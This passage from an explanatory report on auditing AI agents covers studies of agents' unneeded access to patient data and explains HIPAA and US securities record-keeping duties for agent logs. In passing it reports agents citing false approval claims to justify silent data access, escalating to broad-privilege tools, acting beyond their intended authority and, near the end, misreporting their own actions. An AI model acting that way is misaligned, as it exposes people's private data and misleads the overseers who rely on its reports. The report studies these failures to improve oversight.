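These are best-case figures, because the instructions for both model reviewers included the criterion that the researchers had used to label the tasks. The reviewers were to block the identifier tool if clinical and laboratory data were enough, and allow it if the task inherently required identity, contact or insurance details. The fixed rule looked up each task's label, so it could not make a mistake. A hospital would have to write its own criterion and apply it to mixed tasks, such as a request for prior authorisation, which needs both a member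 number and a treatment history. The test for wrongly blocked calls covered only plain and urgent requests.

When nobody supplies the criterion, unneeded access may fall by much less. Zhang and colleagues had agents justify each planned call from the user's words and remove those they could not justify. On moderately specific and vague requests, the unneeded personal data that agents accessed fell by 43%, and the share of necessary tools that they called fell from 94% to 89%. Justification alone increased unneeded access by 9%, so the benefit came from requiring the agent to remove calls. The tasks and models differ from those in the medical study, but the gap between 43% and that study's reduction of almost 100% is large enough to suggest that supplying the criterion accounted for much of the medical study's reduction.

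A model that reviews its own proposed actions can repeat its mistakes. Huyut had each banking agent's model review actions before they ran, which cut rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of conversations without increasing wrongful refusals. The review made no difference to errors about the 14-day withdrawal period, probably because the reviewer miscounted the days in the same way.

When a hospital knows the type of task in advance, it can avoid the problem by withholding the identifier tool from the agent. Lee and colleagues recommend this where feasible, with model-based checks for free-text requests. They also recommend a logged procedure for overriding refusals, since staff with no legitimate way past a wrongful block may look for a workaround.

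### What the medical experiment leaves out

The tools in the study answered every request immediately. Real databases time out and reject queries, which may make agents less careful. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a choice between narrow and broad tools that could all complete the task, then made the narrow ones fail temporarily. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool at once in 5 of 544 scenarios, after trying one narrow tool in 13 more, and after trying two in another 35. In health care, models used a broad tool unnecessarily in between 1.5% (Claude 4.6 Sonnet) and 64.6% (Qwen3-8B) of scenarios.

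Identifiers are also harder to separate from clinical information in real records. A clinical note may mention the patient's name, employer and daughter in the same paragraph as the diagnosis, so withholding the identifier tool would not keep identifiers from the agent. The tool also returned ten fields at once, so an agent that needed only a phone number also received the Social Security and passport numbers. The study counted such a call as correct, so it does not measure how much unneeded data agents received through necessary calls.

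The markers covered only direct identifiers, which agents tend to protect better than other personal information. In *AgentCIScope*, agents leaked Social Security numbers in 29.4% of cases on average and personal preferences in 84.7%. Claude Opus 5 is newer than the model that made no needless calls in this experiment, but it leaked protected information in 32.5% of tasks, although the instructions in those tasks were designed to encourage disclosure.

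Lee and colleagues searched answers for exact marker values and predetermined fragments of those values, so they would count a paraphrased identifier as silent access even though the answer had disclosed it. They used clinical guidelines and the tools' descriptions to decide which tasks required identifiers, but did not ask clinicians to review those decisions. Access that the study classified as needless is not necessarily illegal or harmful. Judging every call by whether the task required it is stricter than HIPAA, whose minimum necessary standard exempts treatment.

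### What an access log must record

A hospital repeating this analysis on its own agents would need to know what each call was for, which ordinary access logs often don't record. *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage* describes entries from Epic, a widely used records system, as containing a worker's ID, a patient's ID, an action and a time. Such an entry could show that an agent opened a patient's demographic details at 2:15, but not whether the agent was verifying an insurance membership or checking for drug interactions.

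The log therefore needs to record at least the call, the task behind it and the purpose of use, as Lee and colleagues recommend. Purpose alone is too broad, because "treatment" could cover both staging a patient's kidney disease, which doesn't require a phone number, and phoning the patient about the result, which does. The purpose still matters because legal limits on access can depend on it.

Health care already has a standard log format that can hold this information. *Resource AuditEvent*, published by HL7, which maintains the FHIR standard for exchanging health data, requires each log entry to identify the type of event, when the system recorded it, who or what took part and which system reported it. The patient, the purpose of use and the work that prompted the access are optional. In the current version, the field for that work can point to a specific task or service request. A hospital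 could therefore record everything it needs in this format, but it could also follow the format and leave out the task and purpose.

Systems with several agents need more than these fields. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends also logging the authorisation for each call, the chain of delegation at that moment and the result of any access check. The authorisation entry should refer to an actual approval, such as a signed order. If the log copied the agent's statement that it had approval, the false claims that caused most of the silent access under the strictest policy would look legitimate.

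None of this requires the log to hold another copy of the identifiers. An entry can name the fields a tool returned and mask their values, as AWS proposes. To measure how much of that access was silent, the hospital could compare the values with the final answer while the agent is running, then store only whether any appeared in it.

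## HIPAA: what US health care must log and review when agents read patient records

HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, is the main US federal law on the privacy of patient records. Its regulations cover identifiable health information, known as protected health information (PHI). They apply to "covered entities" (health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the clearinghouses that process claims) and to "business associates", the outside firms that handle PHI for a covered entity. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the regulations, and its Office for Civil Rights enforces them.

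The duties to log and review are in the Security Rule, which covers electronic PHI. The Privacy Rule governs who may use or receive PHI and how much of it, and the Breach Notification Rule governs notification after a breach. None of these rules mentions AI agents, so a hospital has to work out how provisions written for staff and ordinary software apply to agents.

### Logging and review under the Security Rule

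The main logging duty, section 164.312(b) in the eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, requires hardware, software or procedures that "record and examine activity" in any system that holds or uses electronic PHI. An agentic system that reads charts uses electronic PHI, so the duty covers the agents' own software as well as the database they query. A hospital that logged only the database would know that an agent had opened a chart, but not where the contents went next.

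Section 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D) requires procedures for regularly reviewing records of system activity, such as audit logs and access reports. A hospital that archives its logs but never reviews them breaks the rule. But the Security Rule doesn't specify which data the logs must contain or how often someone must review them, according to a commentary hosted by Ordr, a security vendor. The hospital decides both, based on what its systems can do and on its risk analysis, an assessment of the threats to its electronic PHI that the rule also requires.

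A hospital must re-evaluate its security when its operations change, and having agents search patient records is such a change. The hospital would struggle to defend a new risk analysis that covered the final request to an insurer but ignored the messages between agents, because AgentLeak and similar tests have shown that those messages can carry a lot of unneeded data.

The Security Rule also requires a unique name or number for each user. It defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access, and HIPAA's definition of a person covers human beings and organisations, so an agent is arguably not a user. Yet the access-control standard in the same section restricts access to "persons or software programs" with access rights, so HHS did expect software to hold such rights. The question matters in practice if every records agent queries the database through one shared account, because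 the log then shows thousands of searches by the same user. A hospital can avoid the dispute by giving each agent its own identifier and recording it alongside the name of the doctor or nurse the agent is working for.

The integrity standard requires protecting electronic PHI from improper alteration or destruction. It matters most when agents write to the chart, but it can also apply to logs, because a log entry that names a patient is usually PHI.

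### How long a hospital must keep its logs

Section 164.316 requires organisations to keep certain documentation for six years. Compliance advisers often cite it as a six-year rule for audit logs, though it is debatable whether the section covers logs. The AWS design described earlier keeps logs for six years.

HIPAA's six-year retention rule applies to written security policies and to a record of any "action, activity or assessment" that the Security Rule requires an organisation to document. On a broad reading, an audit log is a record of activity, so a hospital must keep it for six years. On a narrow reading, the audit-control standard requires a mechanism that records activity but doesn't require anyone to document each event, so the hospital would have to keep its logging policy and risk analysis for six years but could delete raw logs sooner.

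The narrow reading fits the wording better, because the Security Rule is explicit when it requires an organisation to document something, such as security incidents and their outcomes. Deleting logs early is still risky, because HHS has six years from a violation to begin a penalty case, and a hospital without logs may be unable to show what its agents did.

A hospital could keep a short entry for each event, listing the agent, patient, fields, recipient and time, instead of storing the full text of every agent's messages for six years. It could delete the full text once someone has reviewed it, but should keep any text that is evidence of a security incident for the full six years.

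### Is a message between agents a use or a disclosure?

Under the Privacy Rule, "use" means sharing, examining or analysing PHI within the organisation that maintains it, and "disclosure" means releasing PHI, or giving access to it, outside that organisation. The distinction therefore depends on whether PHI is released or made accessible outside the organisation, however many agents handle it.

If a hospital runs two agents and their language model on its own systems, a message between the agents is a "use" under HIPAA. The silent access that Lee and colleagues measured is also a use, because HIPAA's definition includes examination. If a vendor runs one of the agents, a message to that agent is a disclosure to a business associate.

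Many systems fall between these cases because the hospital configures the agents but an outside company hosts the model. Every message an agent reads or writes passes through that company's servers. Under HHS's 2016 guidance on cloud computing, a company that stores or processes PHI for a hospital is a business associate, even if it holds only encrypted data and has no key. The exception for carriers, such as internet providers, is too narrow to cover a company whose model processes the text. An exchange between agents that looks internal to the hospital can therefore involve a disclosure to the outside company every time.

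| Exchange | Status under the Privacy Rule | Minimum necessary standard applies? |
|---|---|---|
| Between two hospital agents, with the model on the hospital's servers | Use | Yes |
| Between two hospital agents, with the model on an outside company's servers | Use, plus disclosure to a business associate | Yes |
| From a hospital agent to a vendor's agent | Disclosure to a business associate | Yes |
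| From that vendor to the company hosting its model | Disclosure to a subcontractor | Yes |
| From the hospital to an insurer, for prior authorisation | Disclosure for payment | Yes |
| From the hospital to a specialist treating the patient | Disclosure for treatment | No |

A hospital can sometimes avoid the question by removing identifiers. The Privacy Rule doesn't apply to properly de-identified data, and one way to de-identify a record is to remove 18 listed types of identifier, including names and most dates. The criteria agent in the earlier example has to check whether the patient has had six weeks of conservative treatment, but it may not need the patient's identity or the date treatment began. The coordinating agent could send it the diagnosis and "seven weeks of physiotherapy", and the hospital could add the name later, in the request to the insurer. This works only if the hospital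 has no reason to think the remaining details could identify the patient.

### The minimum necessary standard and its treatment exception

The minimum necessary standard requires reasonable efforts to limit PHI to what is needed for a given purpose. Under section 164.514(d) (Bricker, *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*), it covers requests for PHI as well as uses and disclosures. An agent that asks another hospital for a whole chart can therefore breach the standard even if that hospital refuses.

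The treatment exception covers only disclosures to a health care provider for treatment and requests by a provider for treatment. It doesn't cover uses inside a hospital, even for treatment, so messages between the hospital's own agents remain subject to the standard.

A hospital has a lot of freedom in how it uses PHI internally. It must identify which groups of staff need access to which categories of PHI, but HHS guidance lets it give everyone involved in treatment the entire record if its policy explains why. An agent working for a treating doctor could presumably read as much as the doctor, while an agent working for a billing clerk should see much less.

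The Privacy Rule classes prior authorisation as payment, not treatment. Another hospital may send the entire chart to help the doctor in the hospital example decide whether to order a scan. But when the agents then seek the insurer's approval, the minimum necessary standard applies to every step, from the database search to the final request. If both searches were logged with the purpose "patient care", an auditor could not tell which rule applied to each.

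For routine disclosures, the hospital can adopt a standard protocol that sets the contents in advance, so nobody has to review each message. Software could check messages against this protocol, which resembles AgentLeak's lists of permitted fields. Other disclosures need individual review. Agents make it harder to tell which disclosures are routine, because a language model may include different fields in two requests for the same scan. If the agent has to fill in a fixed form, the disclosure stays routine.

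### Contracts down the chain of vendors

A hospital must have a business associate contract with a vendor before the vendor receives PHI. The vendor needs a similar contract with any subcontractor that handles the PHI, such as the company hosting its model, and each subcontractor needs one with its own subcontractors that do so. Each contract must impose at least the restrictions that bind the firm above. The Security Rule also applies directly to every firm in the chain, so the criteria agent's vendor has its own duty to log and review.

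A hospital's contract may not authorise a business associate to use or disclose PHI in a way that would violate the Privacy Rule if the hospital did it, according to HHS's *Minimum Necessary* Q&A.

The mandatory terms are less useful to an auditor. The vendor must report breaches, security incidents and any use of PHI that the contract doesn't allow. It must also make its books and records on PHI available to HHS, but no mandatory term gives the hospital the same access. The hospital therefore has to negotiate for the vendor's logs and for those of the vendor's subcontractors, with which the hospital usually has no contract.

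When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy the PHI if feasible, and its logs may contain some. Unless the hospital has copies of those logs by then, the vendor could destroy the evidence by complying with the contract.

### What patients can find out

A patient can ask a covered entity for an "accounting of disclosures", a list of who received their PHI over the previous six years, when and why. Most of what agents do would not appear on it, because internal uses aren't disclosures and the right also excludes disclosures for treatment, payment and health care operations (which include quality reviews and other administration). If everything in the hospital example went as intended, the list would include none of the agents' messages. But a message to the wrong company would belong on it, because the exclusion covers only disclosures that the Privacy Rule permits.

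Congress tried to extend this right in 2009 by telling HHS to include disclosures for treatment, payment and operations made through electronic health records in the previous three years. In 2011 HHS went further and proposed an "access report" that would show patients who had opened their electronic records, including people inside the organisation. Hospitals objected to the burden, and in 2018 HHS said it intended to withdraw the proposal. A patient could have learned about the records agent's searches from an access report, but probably not about the messages that followed.

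Patients are more likely to learn of a problem through a breach notice. Under HIPAA, any use or disclosure of unsecured PHI that violates the Privacy Rule is presumed to be a breach unless the organisation shows a low probability that the PHI was compromised. It must consider at least four factors: what the PHI was, who received or used it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the organisation has reduced the risk. HHS has said that violations of the minimum necessary standard can also be breaches, so even a message between two of a hospital's own agents may need this assessment if it contains more PHI than necessary. Most such messages would probably not count as breaches, because the data never left the hospital. Some good-faith mistakes by staff and other authorised persons are also exempt, but it is unclear whether an agent's mistake qualifies.

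The hospital has the burden of proof, so it has a strong reason to log messages that leave its control. If an agent sends a chart to the wrong vendor and nobody has a record of the chart's contents, the hospital will struggle to show that the risk was low.

A hospital must notify patients of a breach without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering it. If the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state, the hospital must also notify the news media. The 60 days begin when the hospital knows of the breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. They can therefore begin before anyone reads the logs that show the breach, because HHS could argue that a diligent hospital would have read them.

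### Does HIPAA already require a log of every agent step?

Some advisers to health care organisations recommend logging everything an agent does. *From Static Compliance to Living Compliance*, which the law firm Foley & Lardner wrote with the founders of an AI company, says that "every agent action must be logged" with enough context to reconstruct the reasons for it. The article presents this as necessary for defending an audit and cites no HIPAA provision that requires it.

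One legal argument for the strict view is that the audit-control standard refers to "activity" without exempting any kind, and a message between agents is activity in a system that uses PHI. An organisation can examine that activity only if it has recorded it.

But the standard doesn't require a record of *all* activity, and it doesn't list the fields to log. The Security Rule also lets each organisation choose reasonable measures based on its size, systems, costs and risks. Bricker's *HIPAA Security Regulations* reproduces HHS's explanation that its original proposal had listed audit trails and event reporting among the mechanisms for data sent over networks, and that the final rule consolidated such provisions. HHS may have meant to relax those requirements or only to shorten the text, so the rule's history doesn't settle what must be logged.

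A court decision also favours the looser view. In 2021 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned a penalty of about $4.3 million against the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center, which had lost unencrypted devices. The Security Rule required "a mechanism" for encryption, and the court held that the hospital had one, even though staff had not used it on every device. The audit-control standard also requires mechanisms, so a hospital could argue that it complies if its logging works but misses some messages. However, the decision concerned encryption, not logging, and it binds courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

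In January 2025 HHS published a proposal to change the Security Rule. It would require organisations to record activity in their relevant systems in real time, and would define activity to include accessing, transmitting and copying electronic PHI. This definition would cover most messages and tool calls that contain patient data. The proposal is some evidence that the current text requires less, although agencies sometimes propose new wording to clarify a duty they think already exists.

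The proposal is not law. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), a post by the trade group for makers of health record software, reports that HHS has removed the final rule from its current agenda, which delays it to at least July 2027. The association wants HHS to consider a new proposal instead.

HIPAA's text therefore better supports a duty for hospitals to have some way to record and examine what their agents do with PHI than a duty to log every step. Under this reading, a hospital's risk analysis must justify the level of detail. A hospital would struggle to justify leaving out database searches or messages to outside vendors, but the case for storing every draft and every line of a model's reasoning is much weaker.

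### The Privacy Rule changes of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, HHS published changes to the Privacy Rule. *Department of Health and Human Services* (B-338944), a report from GAO, the congressional watchdog, gives the effective date as 19 January 2027, so none of the changes is in force in December 2026. Organisations have until July 2027 to comply. The GAO report, dated 3 December, reviews whether HHS followed the required procedure and doesn't assess the policy.

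The changes matter to agents mostly because they affect how PHI moves. In an investor newsletter, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*, Gayed (2026) describes a new permission to disclose PHI without the patient's authorisation to social services agencies, community organisations and similar bodies when they help coordinate the patient's care. A hospital agent could then send details of a patient's diabetes to a housing agency. HIPAA would not usually bind the agency, so the hospital's record of the message may be the last one HIPAA requires.

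Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that organisations must also answer patients' requests for their records within 15 days instead of 30, with one possible extension. Patients already have a right to access records that an organisation uses to make decisions about them. If a hospital uses a case summary in an agent's shared memory in this way, the summary probably falls under that right, and the hospital will have to find it within the shorter deadline.

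One proposed change to HIPAA's minimum necessary standard would directly affect audits of agents. The standard currently applies when an insurer coordinates a member's care, because that work counts as health care operations. Hooper Lundy's *HIPAA Proposed Rule Removing Barriers to Care Coordination*, a law firm's summary of the 2021 proposal, describes a new exception for such work by insurers and providers. The exception would cover uses as well as disclosures, so it would apply to messages between an organisation's own agents. In July 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) still listed an exception for disclosures involving insurers as only a possible part of the final rule. Insurers should check the amended section 164.502(b) before they relax any limits on their agents. The existing standard applies until at least January.

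From 19 January, the changes also mean that pharmacies will no longer need patients to sign for a privacy notice or have to keep existing signatures, according to *The end of "sign here for HIPAA" is on the horizon* (2026) from NCPA, the pharmacists' association. This does not affect how long an organisation keeps audit logs. Pennic also reports extra time for revising some business associate contracts, and hospitals could use the revisions to ask vendors for access to their agents' logs.

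### Certified health record software

HHS also runs a certification programme for health record software, and its audit criteria are more specific than the Security Rule. Certification is voluntary for software makers, but hospitals need certified software to avoid Medicare payment cuts.

Under the criteria HHS adopted before its latest overhaul, certified software had to record who took which action on which patient's data, and when. It had to prevent its own functions from changing or deleting those entries, detect alterations to the log, and let users produce a report for a chosen period. But the certificate covers only the records software, and an agentic system connected to it may not be certified. The records software would log the records agent's search, but it has no access to the message in which that agent passes on the results.

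In December 2025, HHS proposed to remove more than half of the programme's criteria to reduce the burden on software makers. Inside Privacy's *OMB Publishes 2026 Unified Agenda* lists a final rule on health data and technology among HHS's planned rules. If HHS adopts cuts on that scale, a certificate will cover far fewer functions, so hospitals should ask vendors which audit functions they have tested.

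### What HHS has said about AI

In its January 2025 proposal for the Security Rule, HHS said that HIPAA protects electronic PHI in the training data and models that a covered entity maintains. It also said that organisations should include AI tools in their risk analysis and consider what PHI a tool can access, who receives that data and who receives the output. HHS was writing about AI tools in general, but these questions also suit agents.

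Rules against "information blocking" bar software makers and providers from obstructing lawful access to records. The December 2025 proposal would clarify that these rules also protect access by automated means, including autonomous AI systems. Hospitals could then find it harder to refuse an outside agent simply because it is an agent. Neither proposal specifies which of their own agents' steps hospitals must log.

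### Penalties for access that nobody reviewed

HHS has penalised hospitals that failed to review access to patient records. In 2017 Memorial Healthcare System, which runs hospitals in Florida, paid $5.5 million to settle a case involving the protected health information of 115,143 people. About 80,000 of them had their records exposed when someone used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office almost daily for a year. According to HHS, Memorial had failed to review its records of system activity regularly, although its risk analyses had identified the danger for several years.

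Montefiore Medical Center in New York paid $4.75 million in 2024 after an employee stole the data of 12,517 patients over six months in 2013 and sold it to an identity theft ring. The hospital learned of the theft only when the police contacted it in 2015. HHS said the hospital had failed to analyse risks, monitor system activity, and have mechanisms to record and examine that activity.

Both sums are smaller than the average cost of a health care breach, which Saul Ewing's *Three Healthcare Cybersecurity Items* puts at $6.64 million, citing IBM's 2026 study. Both cases were settled, so no court tested HHS's reading of the rules. In each case, people had misused their ordinary access to records.

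They are still relevant to agents because the Memorial intruder used a working login, as an agent does. Hospitals often look for snooping by checking for staff who open unusually many charts or those of relatives and neighbours. These signs are less useful for an agent, which has no relatives or neighbours and may open hundreds of charts an hour as part of its job. To notice misuse, a reviewer would have to compare each of the agent's searches with the task that prompted it, which is a further reason to log the task.

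## US brokers and investment advisers: record-keeping and supervision of agents

HIPAA leaves each hospital to decide what its logs contain. The securities rules for US brokers and investment advisers are more specific. They list the kinds of records a firm must create or keep, and how long it must keep them. Regulators wrote most of that list with letters, memos and order tickets in mind, so a firm whose AI agents work on customers' accounts has to decide whether the agents' messages fit any of the listed kinds.

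The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency that regulates securities markets. Brokers also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its member firms under the SEC's oversight. Almost every broker that deals with the public must join FINRA. Investment advisers charge for advice rather than for carrying out trades. They don't belong to FINRA, and the larger ones answer directly to the SEC.

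| Rule | Who must follow it | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-3 | Brokers | Create certain records, such as order tickets and customer profiles |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Brokers | Keep those records and business communications, mostly for three or six years |
| SEC Rule 204-2 | Advisers | Create and keep certain records, including written communications about advice and orders, mostly for five years |
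| FINRA Rule 3110 | Brokers | Supervise the business, including its transactions and communications |
| SEC Rule 206(4)-7 | Advisers | Adopt written compliance policies and review them every year |
| SEC Regulation S-P | Both | Protect customer information and notify customers of breaches |

None of these rules mentions AI agents, and FINRA calls its rules technologically neutral. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports that a panel of securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers agreed in July 2026 that existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work.

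### Two ways to store electronic records

Rule 17a-4 offers brokers two ways to store the electronic records they must keep. The older is a system in which nobody can overwrite or erase a record until its retention period ends. In 2022 the SEC added the option of using an ordinary editable system, provided it maintains a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, from which the broker can recreate the original record.

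Suppose an agent changes a customer's risk tolerance from "moderate" to "high" in a profile that the broker must keep. A broker using unalterable storage keeps both versions. A broker using the audit-trail method can replace the old value, but the trail must show when the change happened and let an examiner restore "moderate". It must also identify the individual who made the change, "if applicable". An agent is not an individual, so a careful firm would record both the agent's identifier and the employee it was working for.

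An agent's shared memory usually meets neither standard, because agents overwrite it as they work. If required information accumulates there, the broker needs to copy it to a compliant archive. Both methods, like the tamper-evident logs discussed later, protect a record only after it is stored.

Advisers have more freedom than brokers. Rule 204-2 requires them to protect electronic records from loss, alteration and destruction, but they don't have to use either of these two methods.

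### FINRA's advice on agents

FINRA (2025) warned in its 2026 annual oversight report that agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended. Their multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace, which complicates an audit. Agents working on sensitive data "may unintentionally store, explore, disclose or misuse" it. "Explore" seems to cover the silent access that Lee and colleagues measured. FINRA also mentioned agents that lack specialist knowledge, and agents whose training rewards lead them to make decisions that hurt investors.

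Its suggestions for agents were mostly questions for firms to consider, such as how to track an agent's actions and where to require human review. For generative AI in general, it more concretely suggested storing logs of prompts and outputs, recording which model version the firm used and when, and having people check outputs regularly.

FINRA wrote that the report "does not create any new legal or regulatory requirements" and told readers not to infer that firms must adopt practices beyond the existing rules. However, some of the report's suggestions overlap with existing duties.

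| FINRA's suggestion | Nearest binding duty |
|---|---|
| Store prompts and outputs | Keep business communications (Rule 17a-4), though it is unsettled whether prompts count |
| Record the model version | No specific duty |
| Track agents' actions and decisions | Create order tickets (Rule 17a-3) and supervise the business (Rule 3110) |
| Monitor agents' access to systems and data | Protect customer information (Regulation S-P) |
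| Require human review at chosen points | Supervise the business (Rule 3110) |

In January 2026, FINRA described how firms were starting to use agents and asked members about their approach (InvestmentNews, *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*, 2026). Its next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, gives firmer advice. According to Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026), FINRA suggests detailed activity logs, narrow access to systems and clear authority to shut an agent down. It also suggests keeping agents out of systems that trade, make payments or modify accounts. A quarter of member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

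These are also suggestions, but Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system reasonably designed for the firm's business. A broker that gave an agent trading access and kept no log of its activity would now have to explain why that was reasonable despite FINRA's published warnings.

### Are prompts business records?

Rule 17a-4(b)(4) requires a broker to keep all communications it receives or sends "relating to its business as such", including "inter-office memoranda and communications". Neither the SEC nor FINRA has decided whether the rule covers a prompt or a model's reply.

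Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses*, imagine a compliance officer who uses a personal ChatGPT account to draft a supervisory procedure. The firm adopts the draft, which turns out to lack key elements, and FINRA asks who wrote it. The officer has not kept the prompts or the replies. Whether the firm has broken the record-keeping rule depends largely on whether the officer's exchange with ChatGPT counts as communication or as the use of a tool.

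Saurack (2026), in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, explains the disagreement over whether firms must keep prompts as a question of whether a prompt is like an internet search, which firms have not historically had to keep, or like a message to a colleague, which Rule 17a-4 covers.

Diamond and Sheridan give arguments for and against a duty to keep prompts. Against it, they say that communication ordinarily takes place between people, whereas typing a prompt gives software a command, much like entering a formula in a spreadsheet. They also suggest that drafting a compliance procedure may be too remote from trading securities to count as business "as such". Third, they argue that the rule names inter-office memoranda, so these may be the only one-sided communications it covers. That argument is weak because the rule introduces the memoranda with "including", which normally signals examples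 rather than a complete list.

The second argument also looks risky after a February 2026 decision by a federal court in Illinois. The SEC had sued Arete Wealth Management for not keeping text messages, some of them about compliance. Arete argued that "business as such" was unconstitutionally vague and that some of the messages had nothing to do with its securities business. The court let the claim proceed but has not yet decided whether Arete broke the rule.

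On the other side, Diamond and Sheridan point out that FINRA already treats AI-written material for the public as the firm's own communication and requires firms to keep records of chatbot exchanges with investors. A prompt to a public AI service also goes to an outside company whose staff may read it, though this argument doesn't apply to a model that a broker runs on its own servers.

They also argue that keeping prompts and replies serves the rule's purpose, because they would show an examiner how the firm reached a decision. That is true, but a record can help examiners without being required. The SEC doesn't generally require brokers to record phone calls, even though recordings would also help examiners.

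### Messages between agents

The argument that only people communicate is strongest for messages between AI agents, because no human writes or reads them. Brokers' programs have also exchanged automated messages for decades, and it would be odd to call every one an inter-office memorandum.

Agents' messages can contain the reasoning that firms used to put in memos. Suppose a broker uses agents to prepare investment recommendations. A research agent reports to the coordinating agent that one bond fund has lower fees but charges for early withdrawal, and that this customer may need the money within two years. The coordinating agent chooses a different fund, a drafting agent writes the email, and an employee approves and sends it. If a human analyst had emailed the same report to a colleague, the broker would have had to keep it.

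The duty could be limited to keeping the outputs that the firm sends or relies on. The rule gives this some support, since it covers communications "sent" and so seems to leave out unsent drafts. But "relied on" is hard to apply to agents. Each agent in a chain relies on the one before it, as the coordinating agent relied on the research agent's report, so the test could cover nearly every message. If only reliance by a person counts, the research agent's report falls outside the test because the employee saw only the email, even though the report explains the recommendation.

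A more workable test is whether the broker would have to keep the message if an employee had written it. No regulator has adopted this test, but it fits the principle that the rules are technology-neutral. The table applies the test to the example.

| Item | How strong is the case that the broker must keep it? |
|---|---|
| Email to the customer | Clear |
| Order ticket, if the customer buys the fund | Clear, under Rule 17a-3 |
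| Facts about the customer that the broker must have on file | Clear for the facts, but not for the message that contained them |
| Research agent's report | Fairly strong, because it does the work of an internal memo |
| The same report from an agent that a vendor runs | Stronger, because it also comes from another company |
| Employee's prompt requesting a recommendation | Unsettled, and stronger if it contains instructions about the customer |
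| Search of a fund database | Weak, because it resembles an internet search |
| Unsent drafts and the model's reasoning | Weak, because nobody sent them |

The case is weaker for advisers. Rule 204-2 covers written communications that an adviser sends or receives on listed subjects, including advice given or "proposed to be given", but it doesn't mention internal memoranda. The research agent's report would be on a listed subject, but an adviser could argue that it never sent the report to anyone. Advisor Perspectives (2026) says advisers are responsible for determining whether prompts and outputs that contain communications about advice are records. It also warns advisers against simply banning AI in their compliance manuals, because examiners may find that staff use it anyway.

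If an agent's message is a required record, Rule 17a-4 requires the broker to keep a copy of the communication itself. AWS's proposal to mask identifiers before storing a log works for an activity log, but a broker that masked the account number in a required message would no longer have a true copy. The broker would have to keep the original for at least three years and restrict who could read it, so it is better to stop agents from putting unneeded data into their messages.

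An outside firm that maintains a broker's required records must generally give the SEC a written undertaking to let examiners inspect them, although brokers with independent access to records in cloud storage have an alternative. A broker whose vendor holds the only copy of an AI agent's report therefore needs to determine whether the report is a required record before signing the vendor's contract.

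### Advice from law firms, and possible changes to the rules

Most published legal advice favours keeping more records. Saurack recommends treating AI interactions tied to customer information as records by default, on the ordinary retention schedules. Diamond and Sheridan suggest that firms that want little compliance risk should allow only approved AI services that save prompts and replies. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) also suggests providing approved tools, so that staff are less likely to use unsupervised ones. Skadden's *How and When SEC Recordkeeping Rules May Apply to AI-Generated Content* (2024) says that several SEC provisions may apply to the AI features in Zoom's and Microsoft's products.

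The firms are cautious partly because in 2022 the SEC charged 16 Wall Street firms with failing to keep business text messages that staff had sent on personal devices, and the penalties came to more than $1.1 billion. The SEC's current leaders have criticised that enforcement campaign. In 2024, commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda wrote that firms did not seem to have "an achievable path to compliance", according to Milbank (2026), and Paul Atkins, who now chairs the SEC, said a regulator should not have acted that way.

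Diamond and Sheridan therefore think large penalties for failing to keep AI prompts are unlikely under the current administration. But the SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty, so different commissioners could judge what a firm deletes today.

The SEC may also change the wording. Proskauer (2026) reports that the SEC's July 2026 agenda includes a proposal to clarify "business as such" and another to amend Rule 204-2, partly in response to industry requests for rules that reflect modern technology. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) adds that the SEC might remove the phrase altogether. The agenda listed both proposals for October 2026, but neither seems to have appeared by early December, and Proskauer notes that most practitioners don't take such dates seriously. A proposal would also need a public comment period, so firms should plan around the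 existing text for now. Even a clear definition of "business as such" might not help with agents if the SEC left "communications" undefined.

In February 2026 Brian Daly, who directs the SEC division that oversees investment advisers, acknowledged that the agency had not clarified which electronic communications its record-keeping rule covers, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *IM Director Daly Delivers Remarks on AI* (2026). The law firm Cadwalader reported that he also used the speech to ask the industry how securities law should address AI. A month earlier he had said that advisers could use agentic AI to help decide how to vote clients' shares, but not to replace human judgement, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026).

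Following an executive order, the SEC's examination priorities for fiscal 2027 use the term "super intelligence" throughout (Hunter, 2026, *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities*). A search for "artificial intelligence" may therefore miss the relevant passages.

### What supervision adds to storage

Rule 3110 requires a broker to supervise its business, so storing every message its agents produce is not enough to comply. The firm must have written procedures, and registered principals (licensed supervisors) must review its securities transactions and correspondence. The rule also covers internal communications about the securities business, so a broker that classes agents' messages as internal communications needs a procedure for reviewing them. The reviewer must leave evidence of what they examined and when, and merely opening a message doesn't count as a review.

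The rule doesn't require firms to read everything. They can concentrate on the riskiest material, and FINRA's guidance on electronic communications has long allowed them to review random samples. Firms may be tempted to review agents the same way, by sampling the emails they send to customers.

How well that works depends on how often errors appear in the emails. If one email in 500 contains a serious error, a random sample of 200 has a 33% chance of including at least one, and the firm would have to read about 1,500 for a 95% chance. Sampling emails cannot reveal errors that never appear in them. In AgentLeak's finance scenarios, most of the runs that leaked data did not leak it in the final output. Agents can also misreport what they did in their final messages, as some did in Huyut's simulated bank.

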